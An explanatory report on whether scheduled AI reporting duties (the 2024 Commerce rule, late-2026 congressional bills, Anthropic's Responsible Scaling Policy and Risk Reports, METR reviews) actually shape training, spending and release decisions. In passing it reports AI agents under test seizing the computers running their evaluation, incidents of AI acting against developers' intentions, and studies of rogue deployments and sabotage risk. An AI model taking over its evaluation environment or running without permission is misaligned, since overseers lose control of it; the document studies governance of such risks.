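# Whether scheduled reporting requirements influence AI training, budget or release decisions

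## What a scheduled report can change, and by when

Companies that build advanced AI now write many reports on their models' capabilities and risks, some required by law and others by company policy. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, which lawmakers often define by the computing power used to train them. A 2023 US executive order set its initial threshold at 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The case for reporting is that people who make decisions about a risky technology need current facts about it. But whether a report affects those decisions depends heavily on its timing. Even an accurate, punctual and widely read report can change no decisions if the developer has already committed itself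 or if nobody has to act on the findings.

A scheduled report is due on a fixed date or at fixed intervals, regardless of events. California's quarterly risk summaries are an example. An event-triggered report is due after a specific event, such as an accident or the crossing of a threshold. A release report, usually called a model card or system card, is published when a model is released, so its date depends on the decision to release. A scheduled report's date is set in advance, so the report comes before an important decision only by chance or if the schedule was designed that way.

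A company can rewrite its own promises, but a legal duty stands until a legislature, a court or a new government removes it. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily agreed to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate and to be open about how they did so. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) discusses those promises alongside legal duties in the United States and the European Union that cover some of the same facts. Some companies also report without any such duty. OpenAI published measurements of how far AI speeds up its own research in September 2026 and again in November. In the November report, *Research acceleration*, it argued that the law should require all AI labs to do the same.

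### Three decisions and their freeze dates

A scheduled report could affect three kinds of decision: whether to start or continue a training run, whether to commit money and computing power, and whether to release a model. Each has a date after which changing course becomes much harder.

A developer's executives decide on a large training run, within whatever limits its board sets. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board governs safety and security practices across the company, according to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. A run becomes harder to change as it proceeds. Changing the data or the design before it starts takes planning time and may leave some machines idle. Once training begins, each week adds to the computing that a restart would have to repeat.

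Spending decisions can become final much earlier. Executives and boards sign contracts for data centres and chips years before anyone trains a model on them, and the spending is fixed when they sign rather than when they pay. In October 2026, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* put the non-cancellable share of Anthropic's long computing contracts at about 80%. In government, spending is fixed when a president or a legislature sets a budget total.

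Release is often the easiest of the three decisions to reverse when a model runs only on the developer's own servers, because the company can withdraw access. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't call back the copies. Developers also often start using a model internally weeks or months before they release it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined Anthropic's data in 2026, it found three internal models better than any the public had seen. A report due at release comes too late to inform the decision to use such a model for the company's own research.

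The Common Dreams opinion piece, which calls for licensing, says that no US authority can license a frontier model in advance or halt one before it becomes too dangerous. If so, training, budget and release decisions in the United States rest mainly with the companies, and an official who wants to change one after reading a report has to persuade the company.

### How a report can act

A report can most obviously influence a decision by telling the decision-maker something new. Belfield argues that reporting before a training run is little burden because companies "already hold all of the information": they know when and where they will train, and they should already have predictions of what the model will be able to do. That is a good answer to complaints about paperwork, but it also means that a company's own decision-makers have less to learn from the report. Compiling it may still bring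 concerns scattered among staff to the attention of someone senior.

Outsiders start out knowing less. Belfield recalls that, until recently, governments first heard of a powerful new model when the company announced it on its blog. With earlier notice, testers could reserve staff and cyber agencies could prepare defences. Kolt and colleagues suggest that national security experts who learn of a new hacking or biological capability could propose further tests or rules. They also say a government recipient needs the ability to keep secrets, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. Outsiders also need to see the evidence behind a report's conclusions. METR estimated that AI itself accounts for about 80% of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress, but Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number from the public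 version.

Some reports trigger a required step, such as a halt or a formal review, if they show a specified result. Anthropic has imposed a roughly similar arrangement on itself. It plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The weakness is that Anthropic would bear the burden of these measures and also makes the first judgement on whether that point has been reached.

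A report can change its author's decisions before it is filed, because the author knows that filing will come. This is the anticipation effect. Kolt and colleagues expect something like it, writing that compulsory reporting of safety tests could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety, though they present this as a hope and not a measured result. If the effect is real, the timing of a report's influence depends less on its due date, because a developer who expects to disclose a flaw in June may decide to look for it in January.

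### The timing rule

By any of these routes, a report changes a choice only if L > C(t), where L is the loss the report helps to avoid and C(t) is the cost of switching from time t onward. Both exclude money already spent, because no choice can recover it.

Suppose a training run has a budget of $200 million, and its plan contains a flaw, perhaps a badly chosen dataset, that would be worth $60 million to avoid. Before the run starts, switching to a better plan costs $20 million, so acting on a warning then leaves the company $40 million better off. If the same warning arrives when 60% of the computing is done and all of it must be repeated, switching costs $120 million, and a sensible manager who considers only these sums would continue the flawed run.

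The $120 million cost of switching is the new money the company would spend to do the work again. The company has already spent about that much on the run, but that earlier spending doesn't count. If engineers found a $10 million repair that preserved the computing already done, the switch would make sense even at this late stage.

Suppose the switching cost rises in a straight line between the two points. It passes $60 million when 24% of the computing is done, which is the effective freeze date for this flaw. If the report establishes only an even chance that the flaw is real, the expected loss falls to $30 million and the freeze date comes earlier, at 6%.

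Reports due on fixed calendar dates usually miss windows this short. If a training run lasts 100 days at a steady pace and the flaw can be detected only once training has begun, the company has 24 days in which a warning would be useful. If the start date is unrelated to the filing dates, a quarterly report falls due in that window for about one run in four, and an annual report for about one in fifteen. A report due when training reaches 10% would arrive in time on every run.

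In the same example, a $100 million penalty for continuing after a report has revealed the flaw would raise the loss from continuing to $160 million. That exceeds the $120 million cost of switching, so the late report would now change the choice. The effect is similar when outsiders read the report and customers or investors threaten to leave. Without such pressure, the rule covers only losses that the decision-maker bears. If the $60 million loss would fall on the public, a developer that considers only its own accounts has no reason to switch, even before the start.

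### How fast a report goes stale

A report also loses value because its subject changes. If some measure of AI capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over the T months between reports. If d is four months, for example, the measure grows by a factor of about 1.7 over three months, 2.8 over six, and 8 over a year. Time spent preparing the report adds to this growth, because T should be counted from the day of measurement. If a team takes a month to turn its data into a quarterly report, the figures are four months old just before the next report appears, and the factor is 2 instead of 1.7.

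The usual source for a measured value of d is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. Researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The first estimate of its doubling time was about seven months, for the period since 2019. In a January revision, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time at 130.8 days for models since 2023.

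| Time between reports | Growth if d is four months | Growth if d is 130.8 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2.6 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 6.9 times |

The January figure may well understate the pace of growth at the end of 2026. METR's later study of Anthropic found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If doubling the pace halves the doubling time, every factor in the right-hand column is squared, and growth over a year is about 48-fold. This estimate extrapolates from one company and a different set of measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

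The time horizon describes the length of tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work alone. It doesn't describe whole jobs, because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A factor of 2.6 therefore describes the length of tasks and does not mean 2.6 times the danger.

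How quickly a report goes stale depends more on the doubling time of the time horizons than on their level, and the doubling time also seems more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the set of tasks can affect the doubling time more. METR's older tasks gave a doubling time of 165.3 days for the same period since 2023, about a quarter longer than the newer tasks did.

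Scheduled reports can go out of date before the next one is due. The first International AI Safety Report, a yearly survey for governments, appeared in January 2025. By October its chair and two of its writers had put out an early update. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained why. It noted that the best systems' time horizon went from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August, which works out to a doubling every four and a half months or less. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold of two years' progress in one. Within months, it warned in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" that definition, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional by an OpenAI employee. Both statements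 could have been correct when Anthropic made them.

Internal use of AI can change even faster, so a quarterly figure could be badly out of date before anyone outside the company reads it. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents, priced at the company's public rates, rose 62% between September and October 2026.

### Reports and ceilings

Many decisions are subject to an upper limit on spending, computing power or capability that someone set before the report or independently of it. A report can relate to such a limit in two quite different ways.

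A requirements report states what forces, funds or safeguards are needed, to guide a budget or plan. Its usual purpose is to get a ceiling changed. US military planners wrote theirs in 1948 under a budget ceiling that the president had already fixed. Such a report succeeds if the ceiling changes, or if the people under it divide the money differently. Otherwise, it leaves a record of the gap between what its authors thought necessary and what they got.

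A report may also measure a company's conduct against a set limit. The companies at Seoul promised to develop a model further only if they judged that the remaining risks would stay below set thresholds, and a report could show whether they kept that promise. Belfield suggests announcing the expected computing power, the length of the run, the data and the predicted capability before training begins, so that outsiders can check the four against one another and later compare the plan with what the company did. A report that keeps a developer within the limit may leave little evidence of its influence, because the breach it prevented never happened.

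A company might report that it is close to its own limit and, in the same document, propose to redefine that limit. It is then worth asking whether the company changed its conduct or the limit.

### The test for each case

For AI laws and defence budgets alike, the same four facts determine whether a scheduled report influenced a decision: when the report arrived, which decision was still open, what consequence was attached, and what changed that would not have changed without the report. Dates and documents can usually establish the first three. The fourth is hard to establish because a change that follows a report may have another cause.

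Events in 2026 offer many other explanations for changes that might be credited to a scheduled report. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) to work on safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, connects this to a wave of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions. If a quarterly filing had been due in the same weeks, it would have appeared to cause the slowdown. Changes in staffing are also hard to attribute. Documented work on safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77% between January and September, a period that ends with the company's first report on research acceleration. But OpenAI says the growth picked up after its response to a July incident in which AI agents under test took over the computers running their evaluation.

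Looking only at what changes after a filing can also understate a report's effect. If a developer fixes a problem in the spring because it must report in the summer, nothing changes after the filing, and the report appears to have had no effect. Better evidence would be a dated decision that cites the report, a burst of corrections just before each deadline, or a difference between companies that had to report and similar companies that did not.

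## Advance notice of AI training runs in US federal rules, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2025 the US government worked towards a rule under which companies would declare large AI training runs before starting them. The work began with *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Under Section 4.2, the Secretary of Commerce had to require ongoing reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

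The order also used the threshold of 10^26 computing operations already described, because a developer can state how much computing a training run will use before there is a model to test. Companies training above that level had to disclose their current and planned training, how they protected it from intruders, who held the model's weights, and how they guarded those weights. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and describe any fixes.

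Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. The threshold was a theoretical 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size can perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days at full speed, or about 29 days at 40% of full speed. Its owner could start and finish a reportable run between two quarterly filings, which is a good reason to ask about plans as well as past activity.

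The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Commerce Department's proposed rule, published in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, relied on a part of the act that lets the president demand reports, inspect records and study whether American industry can supply the national defence. The department therefore justified the reports by military need. It wanted to know which models were reliable and secure enough for defence products, what adversaries might do with them, and whether it should act to "stimulate development" of more. A company that declared a huge training run might have received encouragement rather than an objection. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that this Cold War defence law fitted awkwardly with an order that also dealt with discrimination and lost jobs.

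### Quarterly notices, six months ahead

The proposed rule would have required each company to email the department's Bureau of Industry and Security by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing the large training runs and clusters it planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October, because the regulatory text counts the six months from the notice, although the rule's introduction counts them from the end of the quarter. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to supply anything missing from a filing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company with nothing more to declare would have to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

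The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that compliance would take a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two weeks of one person's work per quarter.

If a company settles its plans at least six months ahead, it first reports a run in a notice filed three to six months before the run starts. If the bureau sends its questions at once, it receives answers a month later, two to five months before the start. A flawed plan is still cheap to change then. A release report would arrive after the company had spent the whole budget, and a quarterly report on current activity would usually come too late. Of the common reporting designs, forward-looking notice is the most likely to arrive before the freeze date for training.

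Companies that plan late give less advance notice. If a company decides on a run two months before it starts, the first notice comes after the start in a third of cases, and the detailed answers come too late in two thirds. The draft also set no deadline for the bureau to send its questions. Even six months' notice usually comes too late to affect spending decisions, because a company that expects to take over a cluster in the summer has normally signed for it long before.

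An early report also contains less information, because red-team results exist only for models that a company has already trained. Belfield would include predicted capabilities. The draft rule didn't list them among its compulsory topics, though the bureau could have asked about them.

### What the government received before January 2025

The quarterly system never started, but the bureau did send a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning advanced AI models. Some of them completed it, according to the Federal Register notice. Public comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, so the earliest realistic date for a first quarterly notice was 15 January 2025. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, when AGORA, a tracker of AI laws, copied it for its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced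 Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Donald Trump rescinded the underlying order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

No public record shows that a company delayed, resized or redesigned a training run because of the survey or the proposed rule. The survey answers are secret because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. An official could therefore have raised a concern privately, and a company could have acted on it without the public knowing. Still, there is little reason to suspect a large hidden effect, because the bureau noted that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and nothing reported in a survey answer obliged anyone to act.

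Companies might also have changed their plans in anticipation of the rule, but they had only four months between its proposal and the date the order was revoked. By November 2024, many people expected the incoming administration to drop the order.

### Notice without a power to object

Someone with authority over training plans can change them for safety reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No federal rule required notice of that run. Amodei also proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*.

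The 2024 draft rule gave the government no comparable authority. The bureau could ask questions and require complete answers, but the draft contained no procedure for objecting to a plan. Early notice comes while a developer can still change its plans easily, but it gives the developer no new reason to change them. If the danger falls mainly on the public, a company can file an accurate notice in April, answer every question in May and start the same run in July.

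The government could still have changed its own decisions. The department mentioned investing in defences against dangerous capabilities and deciding which models were fit for military products. Officials might also have persuaded a company that wanted government business, or threatened to use powers under other laws against it.

Events in June 2026 showed how far those other powers extend. Trump's order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The same month, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the result de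 facto licensing without explicit authority from Congress. An administration determined to stop a model may therefore be able to do so without a dedicated law. But in this case the process began after training, with an April announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities rather than a scheduled report.

Companies can reasonably object to early notice because a leaked plan for a run six months away can reveal their strategy to rivals. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. Secrecy rules stop officials from publishing the information but don't stop spies from stealing it, and a list of the country's largest clusters and their protections would be valuable to them. These risks are a strong reason to keep the first notice short, but a weaker reason not to require one, since a run's size and date reveal much less than its methods.

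Burden is a weaker objection for companies that can afford a 10^26-operation run, at least on the bureau's estimate. But more companies exceed a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, and the department expected to have to update the threshold.

Changing plans are a harder problem, because six months before a run its size and date may be guesses, and the company may still cancel it. Quarterly updates handle this well enough as long as officials use the notice only for information. If officials could veto a declared plan, the notice would matter more, but companies might be less candid, since they would have a reason to declare late, describe the run vaguely or list several versions.

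### The three bills of late 2026

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. The table compares them with the abandoned 2024 rule.

| Proposal | What the government would receive | When | What it could do |
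|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, 2024 | Planned runs and clusters, then answers to questions | Quarterly, six months ahead | Ask more questions |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Summaries of risk from internal use | At least every three months, unless both sides agree another schedule | Suspend or restrict development if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| | Outside assessments of the largest developers | At least every six months | |
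| | Reports on new models | By release | |
| | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours | |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations by independent organisations | Before release | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Tests by government evaluators inside companies | Before internal use or release | Block release, order an emergency halt, limit the growth of capabilities |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, comes closest to a system of scheduled reports. Its quarterly summaries resemble California's quarterly risk summaries, and its outside assessors would send their findings to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften them first. The bill would also forbid a large developer to develop a frontier model without a current registration. The registration covers the company's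 name, addresses, owners and contacts but not its planned runs, so it doesn't give advance notice of training. The fine for developing without a registration is $10,000 a day, compared with a cost of $2 million a day for a $200 million run lasting 100 days.

The July text also requires each large developer to explain how it uses risk assessments to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, but not how it uses them to decide whether to train one. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict development only in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A plan for a future training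 run, even a worrying one, would rarely qualify. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the July bill, similarly criticizes it for giving the government a great deal of information but letting it act only on large events.

Trahan has since revised the bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan published a summary on 19 November but no bill text in the following week (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three and say it sets no binding federal safety standards.

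Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill attaches the clearest consequence to a report, because a developer couldn't release its model without approval. The developer would already have paid for the training by then, but the bill could still influence a training run through the anticipation effect, if a company redesigns a model that it expects the regulator to refuse. Much would depend on what happens when the regulator is slow. A narrower bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would let the company go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

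Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Act would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The Act's tests would come before internal use, earlier than MONITOR's approval. It is also the only one of the three with a direct power over the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. A limit on computing power would be a ceiling in the strict sense, and to enforce it before a run, the centre would need much the same information about companies' plans as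 was requested under the 2024 rule.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency powers would start almost immediately. At the pace METR estimated in January, AI time horizons would grow about 18-fold in those 18 months.

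## Anthropic's scheduled evaluations and Risk Reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set itself a testing schedule in September 2023, a month before the US executive order. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs. Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The company has revised the policy eight times. It still reports on a schedule, but it withdrew the promise to pause in February 2026.

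### The three-month interval

The original policy required tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts both the computing power used in training and the gains from better algorithms. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning in one round would therefore still be a factor of 1.5 below that level after growing fourfold. Combined with the promise to pause, this schedule was close to ideal on paper, because the company would learn of a danger before reaching it and would have to act.

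The tests were hard to finish on time and weren't precise enough to support the sixfold margin. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its latest evaluations had ended three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic (2026) says staff used the extra days to improve elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect the same month, lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Anthropic also admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques and that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the margin. It dropped the fixed margin because it didn't think the science of evaluation could support one yet.

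Nothing suggests that any decision waited for the late round of evaluations. Anthropic named no training run or release that depended on it, and judged that the lapse posed minimal risk. If the results had shown that a model crossed a threshold, that model would have needed stronger safeguards, but none had crossed one and only the schedule changed.

Anthropic has a fair reason for the longer interval. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so two thorough rounds of tests a year may catch a danger that four hasty ones would miss. The drawback is that capabilities grow more between tests.

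The fourfold trigger in the 2024 rule had an advantage over any calendar interval, because it required testing sooner when progress sped up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, and 81-fold if progress runs at double speed. Fourfold growth then takes about seven and a half months at normal speed but less than four at double speed. The 2026 policy has no fixed multiple that triggers testing.

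### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. It kept a list of safeguards that it planned to put in place regardless of what other companies did. It turned the more demanding standards, which it said it could not commit to following alone, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on several developers. If a careful company stopped development while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

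Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. Version 3.1, in April, made it clearer that the company can still pause in other circumstances.

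In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Mowshowitz reads the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, and that therefore depends mainly on trust. The post also relays forecaster Peter Wildeford's test, which is that voluntary self-governance has largely failed if Anthropic doesn't meet the rules it recommends for everyone, at least while it is ahead.

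Complaints about the dropped commitment continued all year. The organisers of a November public statement against Anthropic cited it, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In a long reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints, he pointed to costly safety decisions the company had taken anyway.

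Anthropic makes a reasonable case against pausing alone. But under its earlier promise to pause, a finding of inadequate safeguards in a scheduled report would have obliged the company to stop. Since February 2026, its executives have decided case by case what such a finding requires.

### How the 2026 schedule works

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report sets out what the company's models can do, their safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it. The report describes the situation on a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication, and covers every model available to the public on that date. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

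Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, but it does publish a separate "off-cycle" analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, the analysis is due within 30 days of that judgement. These release and event-triggered reports fill some of the gaps in the schedule. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and staff can already be using an internal model when the 30 days begin.

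Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The report then goes to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

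If Anthropic starts using an important new model internally between reports, it must explain in the next Risk Report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This review comes after the decision, but it might make executives more careful if they expect to defend their choice later. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to withdraw the model if the decision no longer looks reasonable.

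The facts in a report can be seven months old before the next report replaces them, if Anthropic uses the full 30 days and the full six months. At METR's January doubling time, time horizons roughly triple in that period.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. It hopes the list will force the company to find staff and money for work that competes with commercial priorities. In February 2026 it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for building an internal system that could find weaknesses in its biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October. The published deadline may have helped, but Anthropic had already said it was moderately confident of success, and it could have done the work without a deadline.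 This deadline was for finishing work, which gives managers a more direct reason to assign people than a deadline for describing risks does.

### The February 2026 report

Anthropic had tried out this kind of report before publishing its first Risk Report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would take harmful actions of their own accord, and METR reviewed the result. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model. It had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, because it was struggling to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

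The first full Risk Report accompanied version 3.0 later that month. In the section on automated research and development, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any less capable Claude model was very low. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the top of most of the relevant tests, so those tests could no longer show whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The survey suggested that the model couldn't easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers.

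On 8 May, about ten weeks after the report, METR published its assessment and judged the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions weren't detailed enough, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could replace researchers.

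METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but more evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. Part of the support for Anthropic's conclusion therefore emerged only after release, and a company can't use such evidence to decide whether to release a model.

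Anthropic responded by revising the report. METR published two versions of its review, one based on the section as METR first received it and one that accounted for changes METR expected in the public text. In the updated review, METR still describes a case based primarily on the 16-person survey. METR also recommended a larger sample, more detailed answer options and other evidence that would show acceleration earlier.

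There is no sign that the review changed a deployment. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 before the Risk Report came out, and METR's agreement with the report's conclusion gave the company no reason to withdraw the model. By the time of the review, Anthropic had also announced a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the February assessment of Opus 4.6 didn't cover. That announcement came on 7 April, a month before the review.

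Preparing the report also didn't lead Anthropic to quickly close a serious gap in its safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors, which numbered 133 million according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap had existed for about nine months when the first Risk Report appeared, and it lasted at least five weeks longer. METR couldn't have caught it, because its review covered only automated research. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its second Risk Report, about four months after closing it.

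### METR's four-company report

Between the two Risk Reports, METR tried a different kind of periodic assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It assessed the likelihood of a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents running without the company's knowledge or permission.

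The design has two advantages over a company's own report. Assessing the four companies over the same period makes them easier to compare, and focusing on internal use means the assessment doesn't have to wait for a model's release. Redactions did little to weaken the assessment. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had withheld additional information important to its conclusions.

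METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed, so executives who read it then were reading about agents from at least two months earlier. At METR's January doubling time, time horizons grow by about 40% in 64 days. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview 22 days after the window closed, six weeks before METR's report. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable because the pilot involved four companies, each with confidential material to protect.

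All four companies took part voluntarily, and METR had no power to require a response. No public evidence links the report to a change in a training run or release at any of them. In the most visible development afterwards, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This may not have been a response to the May report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had begun the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

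### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, just inside the six-month limit. The report's coverage date was 15 July, 30 days earlier, which was the maximum gap allowed. Claude Opus 5 came out after that date, as the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes, so the report didn't have to cover it. Anthropic had added the rule on coverage dates only a week before 15 July, saying the rule would help it write thorough reports without having to add very recent changes at short notice.

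In its main finding, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" in February to "low". It also revealed two unreleased models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that staff were using the stronger one, Model 2, heavily to write software and generate training data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2 but wasn't slowing development broadly.

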